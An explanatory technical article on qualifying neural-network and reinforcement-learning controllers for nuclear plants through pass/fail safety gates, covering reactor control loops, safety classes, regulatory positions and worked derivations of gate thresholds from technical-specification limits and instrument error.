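# Pass/fail safety gates for qualifying learned controllers in nuclear plants

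## What a learned plant controller is and what a licence asks of it

Automatic controllers position the valves, pumps and control rods of a nuclear power plant second by second. Most apply short formulas that engineers wrote and tuned. A learned controller does the same job using a control law, usually a neural network, trained on data or in a simulator. Researchers have built such controllers mainly to help nuclear plants adjust their output to grid demand. Before a learned controller may operate a real plant, the plant's owner must show that it keeps the plant within its limits. One proposed way to show this is a set of gates, which are pass/fail tests with fixed thresholds.

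### From the reactor to the grid

In a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type, fission heats water that a pressurizer keeps under enough pressure to stop it boiling. This water flows through a steam generator, where its heat boils water in a separate loop. The steam drives a turbine, which drives an electrical generator that feeds the grid. A valve in front of the turbine sets how much steam gets through, and a controller called the governor moves this valve. Opening the valve raises the plant's output within seconds.

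The generator turns in step with the grid, at 60 hertz in North America. That frequency stays steady only while power stations together supply as much power as consumers draw. When demand jumps, the extra energy comes at first from the spinning machines, which slow down, and the frequency falls until governors let in more steam. Load following means changing a plant's output over minutes and hours to match grid demand, instead of running at a constant level as many nuclear plants do.

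Control is difficult because the parts of the plant respond at very different speeds. *Dynamic Modeling and Load-Following Control of Small Modular Reactors* (2026) describes three control loops: the steam valve regulates turbine power, the feedwater pump regulates steam generator pressure, and the control rods regulate average reactor coolant temperature. The turbine loop responds directly to power demand, and the other two then restore pressure and temperature more slowly.

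Xenon affects the reactor even more slowly. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays with a half-life of about seven hours into xenon-135, a strong absorber of neutrons. At steady power, the xenon disappears as fast as it forms, partly by decaying and partly by absorbing neutrons. After a cut in power, the iodine already present keeps decaying into xenon, but fewer neutrons are available to remove it, so the reactor's balance keeps shifting for hours after the valve has stopped moving. Operators can compensate by changing the amount of boron, another absorber, dissolved in the coolant. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026) presents a controller that computes how much boron or fresh water a human operator should add, given a turbine schedule known 30 minutes ahead. The term "plant controller" therefore covers anything from a system that sends valve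 commands several times a second to one that recommends changes in water chemistry.

### Control and protection

Everything described so far is part of the control system, which keeps the plant at its target. The protection system has a much simpler job. It compares measured values such as power or pressure with setpoints and shuts the reactor down when a value crosses its setpoint. Engineers keep the two systems separate so that a fault in control does not also disable protection.

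*Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues, 2025) simulates the Holos-Quad, a gas-cooled microreactor that produces 22 megawatts of heat. Eight drums around the core, each with neutron-absorbing material on one side, rotate to regulate the power. The learned controller moves only these drums, and separate rods shut the reactor down in an emergency.

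All the learned controllers in this section sit on the control side, but their quality still matters for safety as well as for commercial reasons. A poor controller can repeatedly push the plant towards its protection setpoints, and each time the plant's safety depends on protection working. Unneeded shutdowns also reduce output and put the equipment through hard thermal cycles. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* describes an exercise on AI in plant monitoring run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. When participants considered using AI to justify operation closer to the limits, they insisted all the more on diverse and redundant barriers. They also suggested tight boundaries to keep an AI application within the conditions of its training.

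### PID controllers and trained ones

The conventional controller is the PID controller, short for proportional-integral-derivative. It takes the error e, the gap between target and measurement, and computes its command u from the error, the error's accumulated sum and its rate of change:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The three gains Kp, Ki and Kd fully define the controller, so anyone who knows them can work out what it will do at any error. Tunkle and colleagues tuned them with two optimization routines and arrived at 0.078, 0 and 0.3 for a command in degrees of drum rotation per second. A Ki of zero makes sense because the command is a speed, so the drum's angle already accumulates the error. If power is below target by 2% of full power and the gap is closing by 0.1% a second, the command is 0.078 × 2 − 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.126 degrees per second outward, which lets more neutrons stay in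 the core.

Reinforcement learning finds a control law by trial and error. Each simulated second, the network in the microreactor study received the measured power, the previous power, the next target and the drum angle, and it returned a drum speed. The simulator computed the plant's next state, and the training program scored the step with a reward equal to 2 minus the error, measured in percent of full power. The program then adjusted the network's weights so that actions followed by a high total reward became more likely. Training ran for two million steps, or about 23 days of simulated reactor time. Every attempt followed the same 200-second schedule, in which the target power fell from 100% to 55% and climbed back to 80%. An attempt ended early, forfeiting its remaining reward, if the error exceeded 5% or a drum reached the end of its travel.

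A network can use information that a plain PID cannot, such as the drum angle. The effect of turning a drum by one degree varies with the sine of its angle, so the same turn has twice as much effect at 90 degrees as at 30. A fixed gain is a compromise between the two. A network that receives the angle can adjust for it, but nobody can read the adjustment off the weights.

A controller can also be learned in other ways. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) trains a network to imitate an expert controller that solves an optimization problem at every step, but acknowledges that statistical learning theory is hard to apply to get safety guarantees for the result. *A reinforcement learning approach to augment conventional PID* is more cautious. It keeps the existing PID as the main controller and adds a learned correction for fast power changes of 9 to 15% a minute.

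After training, the engineers normally freeze the network, so its weights no longer change. This makes testing worthwhile, because a test result is evidence only about the controller that was tested. But a frozen network can't adapt if the plant stops behaving like the model used in training. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) reports one of the few trials on real hardware, in a fusion experiment. A frozen network held the plasma's vertical position to within a few millimetres on most pulses, about as well as the PID controller. Its tracking got worse once the plasma current began to ramp down, when the machine no longer behaved like the model.

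In short transients, the network trained to control the microreactor followed the target more closely than the PID controller. Over 300 minutes, long enough for xenon to dominate, the PID controller was more accurate, but the network stayed within a 1% error margin even though it was trained on a 200-second schedule. When the researchers added random noise to the power measurements, the network had the lower error and moved the drums less.

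These are respectable results against a properly tuned baseline, but the simulator treats the whole core as a single point, so it cannot represent one side running hotter than the other. More importantly for a safety gate, Tunkle and colleagues compare the controllers on mean error, accumulated error and control effort, none of which records the worst moment of a run. The University of Michigan's own account of the study, *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* (2025), says that the technique needs extensive validation in more realistic conditions before anyone uses it on a reactor.

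### What US plants use today

Nuclear plants have meanwhile begun using AI for paperwork. IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that nearly all of the 94 operating US reactors could now bring AI into their work and that most had begun to, according to a Russian-language summary, *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026). The tools search archives, draft reports for the regulator and look up how other plants solved similar problems.

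The most widely available of them is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which its developer, Atomic Canyon (2026), opened to plants across North America in August. It answers questions from industry documents with citations and searches records of past operating experience; a troubleshooting guide is still in development. The company's first customer was the Diablo Canyon plant in California, where a manager estimated that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching records. The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) also quotes Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, as saying "there is no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant". He limited that statement to "right now", but in 2026 he still expected people to make the operating decisions for the foreseeable future.

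Some officials want a larger role for AI in nuclear energy. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* covers a December 2025 presentation in which a US Department of Energy scientist described a future where AI shapes nuclear energy as well as drawing power from it. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) already criticises proposals to let language models write licensing documents. Unlike a bad licensing document, a bad valve command takes effect without a reviewer seeing it first.

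### The licence and its safety analysis

A licence is a regulator's permission to operate a plant of a stated design under stated conditions. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission grants it. The licence is based on a safety analysis. The owner lists the events that the plant must withstand (a pump stops, a steam pipe breaks, a control rod withdraws when it should not, the turbine suddenly loses its load), calculates the plant's response to each under pessimistic assumptions, and compares the outcome with the limits. The outcome of each event must be acceptable on its own, and is not averaged with results from other events or from normal operation.

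The control system determines the plant's state when an event begins, and its own malfunction is one of the events this analysis covers. An owner who replaces a PID governor with a neural network has to re-examine both the starting state and the malfunctions, with fewer established methods available. The methods for analysing a PID loop start from a formula that a reviewer can read, which a neural network lacks.

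Ibrahim and Lim (2025) write in *A Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable Explainable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control* that controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning cannot be licensed under present rules, less because of their performance than because they lack evidence an auditor can check. The claim that they cannot be licensed is probably too broad, since a regulator's demands depend on what the controller is allowed to do and what backs it up if it fails. The lack of evidence is hard to dispute, because most studies offer average tracking errors from a simulator, which do not answer the question a safety analysis must address.

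### Why a gate and not a score

A tester can use a gate to answer a question of that form. The tester chooses a quantity and a threshold, fixes and records both before anyone tests the controller, and then runs the test. The threshold has to come first because one chosen afterwards can always be set so that the controller just passes.

This example uses invented figures for two controllers and four test runs, with a 5% limit on how far the turbine may overshoot its normal speed.

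| Controller | Overshoot in the four runs | Average | Gate at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3%, 3%, 3%, 3% | 3.0% | pass |
| B | 1%, 1%, 1%, 7% | 2.5% | fail |

B has the better average and is the one that breaks the limit.

Real data can show the same pattern. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) tested a simple PID controller on simulated changes of reactor power. Its median error was 7.08%, but one run in twenty had an error of about 22% or more, and the worst reached 25.59%. The controller with these large errors was a conventional one, and deliberately basic, so gates are not a special burden on neural networks.

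Trained controllers have a particular need for pass/fail gates because reinforcement learning maximizes a total reward. The microreactor reward penalizes a 4% error lasting one second the same as a 0.04% error lasting a hundred seconds, so training will favor the brief 4% error over a hundred seconds of any error larger than 0.04%. Only the 5% cut-off during training works like a limit, so if the plant has a limit at 3%, the reward does not reflect it.

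### The running example

Ibrahim and Lim, of the KEPCO International Nuclear Graduate School in South Korea, built their Deterministic Assurance Framework (DTAF) around gates of this kind. They test three turbine governors in a simulated pressurized-water reactor. Each governor moves the steam valve to hold the grid frequency while the load changes, and all three face the same eight fixed disturbances. The first is a neural network trained by Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning method that rewards varied actions during training so that the network explores. The second is a PID controller, and the third uses fuzzy logic, which blends hand-written rules relating the error and its trend to a valve movement. An optimizer tuned both conventional controllers across many scenarios to provide a strong comparison for the network. In each scenario the gates cover time spent in unsafe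 conditions, the severity of the transient, the quality of load following and turbine overshoot. A controller that fails one gate in one scenario is disqualified, regardless of its other scores. Ibrahim and Lim report that only the SAC governor passed, and they publish enough of their equations and constants for a reader to assess that result.

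## Deciding the controller's role and the evidence it calls for

The owner has to decide the controller's role before choosing any gates, because the role determines how much harm a wrong output can do, and regulators ask for evidence in proportion to that harm. For example, Ibrahim and Lim trained a network to move a steam valve, and a bad command from it starts to change the steam flow within a second. The same network could instead suggest valve positions to an operator, and a bad suggestion would then take up some of the operator's attention.

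### Safety classes

Nuclear engineers class a function by how much the plant's safety depends on it, whatever technology performs it. The international standard IEC 61226 defines three categories. Category A functions play the principal part in preventing unacceptable consequences from an event such as a pipe break. Automatic reactor shutdown is the usual example. Category B functions complement Category A functions, or keep the plant's main variables in the range that the safety analysis assumes. Category C functions play an auxiliary or indirect part, and functions with no bearing on safety have no category.

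The United States mainly divides plant equipment into safety-related and non-safety. Equipment is safety-related if the plant relies on it, during and after design-basis events, to keep the reactor coolant system intact, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or to prevent or limit a serious release of radioactivity.

Where that line falls depends on which events are in the design basis, and that list may change. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in July 2026 to define "design basis event" in its rules so that safety assessments concentrate on credible, realistic risks. These events determine which equipment needs stricter treatment, so a new list could change a function's class even if the controller stays the same.

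### Four roles

The table shows where each possible role usually falls. An owner still has to work out the class for the particular plant.

| Role | IEC 61226 category | US class | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising an operator | C or none | Non-safety | Accuracy on plant data; trials with operators |
| Choosing setpoints for conventional controllers | B or C | Non-safety | Fixed limits on the setpoints; tests of both controllers together |
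| Moving an actuator in normal operation | B or C | Non-safety | Failure analysis; tests against plant limits; a way for operators to take over |
| Performing a protection function | A | Safety-related | Complete development record; independent verification; redundancy; a justified reliability figure |

Wrong advice affects the plant only if somebody acts on it. The controller that recommends additions of boron or fresh water only gives advice, and xenon changes slowly enough for an operator to check each recommendation. But the operator has to make the check, and Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, points out that people can trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always right. Trials should therefore include some wrong advice to find out whether operators catch it. The class also rises if the safety analysis relies on the action that the advice supports,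 such as starting a pump after a pipe break.

A controller that chooses setpoints leaves the actuators to conventional loops. It might set a PID controller's target to 300 °C, and the PID controller would hold the coolant there whether or not that was a sensible target. Simple limits outside the network can limit the harm from a bad setpoint. For example, if they keep the setpoint within two degrees of a fixed schedule and let it move by at most half a degree a minute, an engineer can work out the worst possible sequence of setpoints without knowing the network's weights. The two controllers still need testing together, because a setpoint that keeps moving up and down can cause large swings in a loop that would settle if the setpoint were constant.

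Direct control of an actuator leaves operators much less time to intervene. In Ibrahim and Lim's model, the steam valve is 68% open when the plant produces 600 megawatts of electricity, and it can move by 15% of its full travel each second. A network stuck on "open" would fully open the valve in just over two seconds, and the model's electrical output would climb towards 882 megawatts, a 47% increase. In a real pressurized-water reactor, the extra steam flow would cool the water returning to the core, and cooler water normally raises the fission rate. A network stuck on "closed" would shut the valve in about four and a half seconds, and the reactor's heat would have nowhere to go until other valves opened. The governor issues a command every twentieth of a second, which is too often for an operator to check each one.

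A protection function can fail by shutting the reactor down for no reason, which is expensive, or by not shutting it down when a limit is at risk. The second fault may stay hidden for years, until the plant needs protection. A reviewer can trace conventional protection logic from the requirement to the code, but a trained network has no line of code that corresponds to a requirement. Bye observes that the nuclear industry has been sceptical even of ordinary digital equipment in protection systems, and concludes that the field does not seem ready for AI there.

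### Why a non-safety controller still matters to the licence

Even a non-safety governor concerns the regulator, because the safety analysis also covers malfunctions of the control system. The owner therefore has to show that the new controller's failures stay within the events the analysis already includes. Otherwise, a failure could put the plant in a condition that nobody has analysed.

Whatever a governor network computes, it cannot open the steam valve beyond 100% or move it faster than the mechanism allows. If the existing analysis assumes an opening at least as large and as fast, from the same starting power, it also covers a network stuck on "open". Closing is usually easier to argue, since a turbine trip shuts separate stop valves in well under a second and the analysis has to cover that event anyway. Opening needs more care when the plant follows load. At full power the steam valves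 are already nearly open, so opening them further adds little, but load following takes the plant to lower power, where the valves have much more travel left.

This argument is attractive because it does not require understanding the network, but it has gaps. A valve that moves back and forth at the wrong rhythm may disturb the plant more than a single full stroke. A controller with several actuators could open the steam valve and withdraw control rods at the same time, which separate analyses of the two events would not cover. The new controller could also cause a familiar event more often. Safety analyses apply stricter limits to events expected during the plant's life than to very rare ones, so an increase in frequency can invalidate an analysis even if the event itself is unchanged.

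The more often a governor causes upsets, the more often one will happen when protection fails. Suppose, using invented figures, that the old governor causes one upset every ten years that needs protection to act, and that protection fails once in 100,000 demands. An upset without protection then happens about once in a million years. If the new governor causes one such upset a year, an upset without protection happens about once in 100,000 years, even with the same protection system.

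An AI tool can increase the demands on a plant's safety systems even if it controls nothing. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC), gives the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then has more unnecessary trips, each trip may shut down the reactor, and the safety systems face avoidable demands.

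### Confining the controller behind independent protection

Given the strict requirements on protection systems, one option is to give a learned controller a limited job and base the safety claim on something else. Bye argues for this using the NRC's three questions about risk: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? If the controller has few inputs and a limited output, engineers can address the first two questions by testing it for its intended use. A conventional backup system handles the consequences. His example is a trained controller in the chemical industry that regulated the level in a tank where a PID controller would not work. He suggests that a nuclear plant could consider something similar if guardrails limited the consequences of a failure.

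The main attraction of confinement is that much less depends on the network. Bye says that AI developers may be content with 94% correct answers, whereas nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. It would be hard to show by testing alone that a neural network meets that requirement. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy NCC Group for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says this is because nobody has fully specified how the system should behave and because its decision process is opaque. The report recommends analysing the whole system around an AI component before the component itself. With confinement, the owner can make a modest claim for the network and rely for the demanding one on equipment that engineers already know how to assess.

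This only works if the two systems are independent. Suppose the controller and the protection system read the same pressure sensor, and the sensor sticks at a normal value. The controller may drive the real pressure up while the protection system still reads it as normal. Multiplying an upset rate by a protection failure rate, as in the example above, is then invalid. US design criteria require control and protection to be separate for this reason, but an owner who adds a learned controller still has to look for new connections through shared sensors, networks or power supplies. Bye leaves open which criteria would show that a system is confined.

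Confinement also has a drawback, because protection usually acts by shutting down the plant. It keeps the reactor safe from a poor controller but does not improve the controller, so the owner still needs gates on ordinary performance. A run-time safety filter can catch some bad commands earlier. If the owner wants to use better control to justify operating closer to a limit, part of the safety claim again depends on the network, and requiring so little evidence for it is no longer justified.

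### DTAF's appeal to a Category A standard

Ibrahim and Lim describe their gates as aligned with several nuclear documents, including "IEC 60880 Category A". IEC 60880 covers software that performs Category A functions, but a governor that holds grid frequency in normal operation would not usually perform one. Ibrahim and Lim say that their controller relies on external limits to protect the plant as a whole, so the Category A functions lie outside the controller. IEC 62138, the companion standard for Categories B and C, looks like a better fit.

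A developer may choose to meet a stricter standard than the role requires, but IEC 60880 largely covers how a team specifies, designs, verifies and documents software throughout its life. Running a finished controller through eight scenarios provides little evidence of that, and Ibrahim and Lim acknowledge that they have not yet fully implemented audits of their tools and quality process. A reviewer should therefore disregard the reference to IEC 60880 when judging their governor. They also cite Section 3.2 of the NRC's AI strategic plan, but the plan's table of contents lists no such section.

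None of this is an objection to the gates. A governor in a lower category is easier to justify, and if an applicant claimed Category A for it, reviewers would apply a standard that the evidence could not meet.

### What regulators have said about AI in control

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, also known as NUREG-2261, covers the fiscal years 2023 to 2027 and defines five levels of autonomy:

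- Level 0: no AI.
- Level 1: AI assists people with work that does not affect plant safety, security or control.
- Level 2: AI makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets and carries out each one.
- Level 3: AI makes the decisions and operates equipment under human oversight.
- Level 4: AI does so without relying on people.

A learned governor would be at Level 3 if operators could supervise it and take over, and at Level 4 otherwise. It counts as autonomous even if its weights are frozen, because the NRC applies that word to systems where training determines both when to act and what to do. A PID governor follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, so it counts as automation. Two controllers that move the same valve can therefore face different scrutiny. Under the NRC's plan, higher levels may require more scrutiny, but the plan is meant to prepare NRC staff for applications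 and doesn't set a test for applicants to pass.

The joint paper by the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC considers both a system's autonomy and the significance of its failure. It gives AI-optimised control and protection algorithms as an example of a use that is high on both. Such a system must either work properly or have sturdier systems around it that can mitigate its failure. The second option is essentially confinement. A governor whose failures have little effect on safety would belong in a less demanding group, so how the regulators would categorise it also depends on the argument about analysed events. The three agencies favour the simplest technology that will do the job, and warn that the consequences of failure may make AI very hard to justify in some applications. They also warn that approval by one agency would not bind the others.

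In the United States, existing rules leave room for AI. An October 2024 assessment for the NRC covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and found the framework generally sufficient, with some areas to address. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that 71 guides had potential gaps, in eight categories that include software for critical applications, periodic testing, and tasks that the guides assume a person will do by hand. Another gap, described in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, is that guidance on keeping control rooms habitable might need to focus on protecting equipment if an autonomous plant has nobody in the room.

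The assessment recommended new guidance on topics including systematic testing for rare events and fail-safe design. In September 2025 an NRC working group was still considering what form any guidance should take, though it preferred guidance documents to new regulations. Dennis acknowledged that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers have difficulty telling whether an application is complete.

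Developers sometimes overstate what these documents require. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial system in which learned models propose actions, fixed rules check them and decisions rest on validated physics. They interpret the 2024 assessment as expecting physics-based models in safety-significant roles, and their abstract states that nuclear guidance now requires this design. The design is sensible, but "requires" is too strong. Their nuclear sources are the gap assessment and a proposed rule, and they concede in the text that the documents they cite do not form one certification regime.

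In Britain, the consultancy Adelard reviewed existing regulation for ONR in *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021). It found the regulator's safety principles strong but said the guidance beneath them needed interpretation for AI. NCC Group's March 2026 report, which builds on that review, generally assumes that developers freeze a model before use, because the owner of a model that keeps learning would have to show that every possible change was safe. The consultants consider this infeasible in most cases. Their reasoning also supports freezing a learned governor, although the report advises ONR and does not set its policy.

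The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 2026 findings come from an exercise on plant monitoring, not control, so they apply to a governor only by analogy. According to the American Nuclear Society, participants found that explainability was not enough on its own for uses with higher safety consequences, and suggested checking AI output against fixed rules or physics models. DTAF includes explanations of the network's actions in its licensing evidence. These explanations may help a reviewer find a fault, but they do not prevent the network from moving the valve incorrectly.

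The NRC's furthest step towards autonomous operation is its proposed Part 57, which the law firm Pillsbury (2026) dates to May 1, 2026. The rule is intended for microreactors and other reactors with comparable risk, and would make remote and autonomous operation possible. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet. The details were not yet settled, and Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026) lists autonomous operation among the subjects on which the NRC sought comments by June 15. The three regulators' joint paper notes that autonomy may be possible without AI, and a simple reactor might run unattended on conventional controllers.

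None of these documents appears to set a numerical acceptance criterion for a learned controller, such as a maximum overshoot or a minimum number of successful runs. Most could not impose one anyway, because NUREG reports are not legally binding, the joint paper states that it is neither requirements nor guidance, and Part 57 is a proposal.

There is also no sign of an approved learned controller in a power reactor, though that is harder to establish. In June 2025, *NRC and Artificial Intelligence* (Hall and Bales, 2025) described AI uses in regulated areas as "coming soon." The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* page, last updated October 29, 2026, mentions no approval of a learned controller, but it is not a register of approvals and would not necessarily mention a decision by another country's regulator.

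For now, an owner who wants pass/fail gates has to derive the thresholds from the plant's own limits and persuade the regulator to accept them. Starting those discussions before testing makes sense. Dennis reports that early meetings and draft reports have helped the NRC and applicants with AI proposals.

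## Deriving gate thresholds from plant limits

A nuclear plant's licence already contains numerical limits, and the safety analysis explains most of them. To set a gate on a variable, the owner must choose which limit to start from and how far short of it to place the threshold to allow for errors in the plant's instruments and the simulator.

### The chain of limits

In the United States, the limits are in the plant's technical specifications, which are part of its licence. Owners derive these specifications from the safety analysis under *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* of the Code of Federal Regulations. For a variable such as coolant pressure, the limits are ordered from the most serious to the most routine.

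| Level | What it is | What happens if the plant crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | A bound that protects a barrier against the release of radioactivity | The owner must shut the reactor down and needs the NRC's permission to restart |
| Analytical limit | The value at which the safety analysis assumes that protection acts | Protection is acting later than the analysis assumes |
| Trip setpoint | The value at which engineers set protection to act | The reactor shuts down automatically |
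| Limiting condition for operation | The minimum equipment performance, or the range of a variable, that safe operation requires | Operators take the remedial action in the specifications or shut down |
| Normal range | The band in which the control system should hold the variable | The control system corrects it, and an alarm may sound |

The regulation calls the setpoint a "limiting safety system setting". The owner must choose it so that the automatic action corrects the problem before the variable reaches a safety limit. Terms vary between documents. Westinghouse calls the analytical limit a "safety analysis limit". Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, uses "operating limits" for the limits beyond which a required safety function could fail.

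In a typical pressurized-water reactor, the coolant is normally at about 2,235 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure, or 15.5 megapascals. A high-pressure trip commonly acts at about 2,385 psi. Salem Study System's *TS 2.0 — Safety Limits and LSSS*, an unofficial draft guide to one US plant's specifications, gives a safety limit of 2,735 psi. The trip is about 150 psi above normal pressure, and the safety limit is about 350 psi above the trip.

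Some safety limits combine several variables. The guide's safety limit for the reactor core combines power, pressure and temperature, because the fuel can tolerate more power when the coolant is cooler or at higher pressure. Several trips together protect this combined limit, and there is no separate safety limit to compare with a trip on power alone.

Most limiting conditions for operation concern equipment, but the regulation also requires one for any process variable that the safety analysis uses as a starting condition for an accident. In an example from an NRC training text, the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psi, which then becomes the limit in the specifications. If a controller lets such a variable drift out of range, the reactor may not trip, but an accident would then start from a state that the analysis does not cover.

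### How instrument error sets the trip

Protection systems act on instrument readings, which never exactly match the true values. Engineers learned to allow for this error partly from experience. In a preview of its setpoint standard, the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2000) says that some early setpoints were equal to the limit in the specifications, which left no apparent margin for error. Others were so close to the end of the instrument's range that drift moved them outside it, and the trip could no longer act.

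The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) accepts the 2018 edition of that standard as a way to meet its regulations. For each random error in a measurement, engineers estimate a range that covers the error with 95% probability, and they need enough data to be 95% confident in the estimate. If they have too little data, they use a bounding value and document the reason. They combine independent random errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, since the errors are unlikely to all be near their extremes in the same direction. They generally have to add errors that depend on each other or that always push the reading the same way.

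The two methods can give very different results. In an NRC example, a pressure transmitter may drift by 0.25% of its span every six months and is calibrated every 24 months. Adding the drifts for the four periods gives 1.0% of span, while taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives 0.5%. The smaller figure is right only if the drift in one period is independent of the drift in the next, so an instrument that always drifts upwards needs the larger one.

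In its setpoint calculations for Beaver Valley Unit 2, a pressurized-water reactor in Pennsylvania, Westinghouse calls the difference between the analytical limit and the setpoint the "total allowance". Engineers subtract the combined instrument error from this allowance to get the margin. In an example for the low-pressure trip, the analytical limit is 1,920 psi and the setpoint is 1,945 psi. The allowance is therefore 25 psi, or 3.1% of the instrument's 800 psi span, and the combined error must not exceed it.

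### Why the gate belongs short of the trip

Suppose a tester sets the pressure gate at the safety limit of 2,735 psi. A poor controller lets the pressure climb to the trip setpoint of 2,385 psi, the protection system shuts the reactor down, and the pressure peaks slightly higher before it falls. The controller passes even though it caused a shutdown, and it would pass however often this happened, because the protection system keeps the pressure below the gate. The gate should fail a controller for needing the protection system at all, so the threshold has to be below the trip setpoint.

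Leaving the protection system out of the simulator does not solve the problem, because the simulated run would continue past the setpoint into conditions the real plant would reach only if protection failed. A pass would show that the controller can recover from a state in which it should no longer be controlling the plant.

Some events are exceptions because they are severe enough that the reactor is supposed to trip. At many plants, a sudden loss of all electrical load at full power is one of them. No governor could pass a gate that forbids a trip in such an event. The tester can instead require that the trip comes in time and that the controller's actions do not make the transient worse than the one in the safety analysis. The tester should decide which events these are before testing, so that a failed run can't be excused later by claiming the trip was expected.

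If the variable also has a limiting condition for operation, that limit is usually closer to normal than the trip is, so the gate may have to be tighter. If the specifications allow operators some time to restore the condition, the gate can limit both the size and the duration of an excursion.

### A worked threshold for reactor power

The high-flux trip shuts the reactor down when the neutron flux, measured by detectors outside the core, indicates that power has risen too far. Specifications for several US pressurized-water reactors set this trip at 109% of rated power. The analytical limit, which is the trip level assumed in the safety analysis, varies more. At one plant it is 112%, because engineers add three percentage points for calibration and measurement errors. This example assumes 118%, a typical value for Westinghouse-designed reactors.

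The Beaver Valley calculations omit the individual instrument error values as proprietary, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose calibrating the detectors against the plant's heat output adds an error of up to 2% of rated power, changes in the flux pattern as control rods move add another 2%, and drift in the electronics adds 1%. If these errors are independent, the combined error is √(2² + 2² + 1²), or 3%.

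The setpoint has plenty of room on the upper side. It is 109%, nine points below the analytical limit of 118%, and instrument error takes up three of those points. At the plant with an analytical limit of 112%, the same error would take up the whole margin.

The controller's gate depends on the lowest true power at which a trip could occur. A channel that reads three points too high will reach 109% when the true power is only 106%, so the controller has to keep the true power below 106% to be reasonably sure of avoiding a trip. The simulator may also underestimate the peak. If we again assume, this time that comparisons with plant data show it can do so by up to two points, the gate drops to 104%.

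| Step | Percent of rated power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trip setpoint | 109 | Plant specifications |
| Instrument error | −3 | Assumed |
| Simulator error | −2 | Assumed |
| **Gate on simulated peak power** | **104** | Result |

This calculation omits the analytical limit because the gate tests whether the controller stays clear of protection. The analytical limit is used to check that protection acts early enough. Raising it from 112% to 118% therefore leaves the gate at 104% unless the owner also moves the setpoint.

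Combining the last two errors as the square root of the sum of their squares would subtract 3.6 points instead of five and give a gate of 105.4%. That is hard to justify here, because a simulator that underestimates one peak will probably underestimate similar ones. If the simulator already adds realistic errors to the measured power, and the tester applies the gate to the measured value, the tester should not subtract the instrument error again.

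The gate threshold is quite sensitive to simulator error. An error of five points would put the gate at 101%, where an ordinary fluctuation at full power could fail a good controller. The owner would then need a better simulator or a lower operating power, because relaxing the gate would only hide the problem.

A gate at 104% is also weak at low power, because a controller could let the reactor jump from 60% to 100% and still pass. Many plants have a separate trip on how fast the flux rises, which could act long before power reached 109%. The tester has to derive a gate for each trip that the controller could plausibly cause.

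### Where DTAF's thresholds come from

Ibrahim and Lim say they set their thresholds in advance to reflect safety and grid-support expectations. They cite international design requirements that call for bounded transients, but derive none of the six thresholds below from a plant's specifications or safety analysis. The last column gives each threshold's nearest real counterpart or its practical meaning. These entries are interpretations, because Ibrahim and Lim do not say where the numbers came from.

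| DTAF quantity | Threshold | Nearest counterpart or meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel temperature | At most 1,500 °C | Well below the melting point of uranium dioxide fuel, around 2,800 °C |
| Rotor speed | At most 1.10 of nominal | Turbine overspeed trips, often near 110% |
| Speed overshoot | At most 5% | About halfway to an overspeed trip |
| GLFI (load following) | At least 0.90 | An average tracking error of about 2.5 megawatts |
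| TSS (transient severity) | At most 1.00 | What the score would be with all its parts at their reference values |
| Grid frequency | At least 49.00 Hz | The start of load shedding on some 50 Hz grids |

The fuel temperature threshold of 1,500 °C is well below the melting point but far above the temperature at which protection would act. In the model, the fuel settles at 820 °C when the reactor runs steadily at its nominal full power of 1,000 megawatts of heat. It would settle at 1,500 °C only at about 2,236 megawatts, or 224% of full power. A real reactor with a high-flux trip at 109% would have shut down well before reaching that power. The steady fuel temperature equivalent to the 104% from the worked example would be 842 °C in this model.

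Another problem with comparing the 1,500 °C threshold to the melting point is that the model has a single temperature for all the fuel. In a real core, the centre of the hottest pellet is much hotter than the average. To protect against melting, an owner would need to calculate this difference and subtract it from the melting point before choosing a limit on the average.

The 5% overshoot limit is the best placed of the six. If the turbine trips at 110% of nominal speed, this limit leaves five percentage points for instrument and simulator error. It also makes the 1.10 limit on rotor speed redundant for the pass/fail verdict, because any run that exceeds 1.10 has already failed by exceeding 1.05. Ibrahim and Lim would still need to identify a turbine and its actual trip setting to justify either number.

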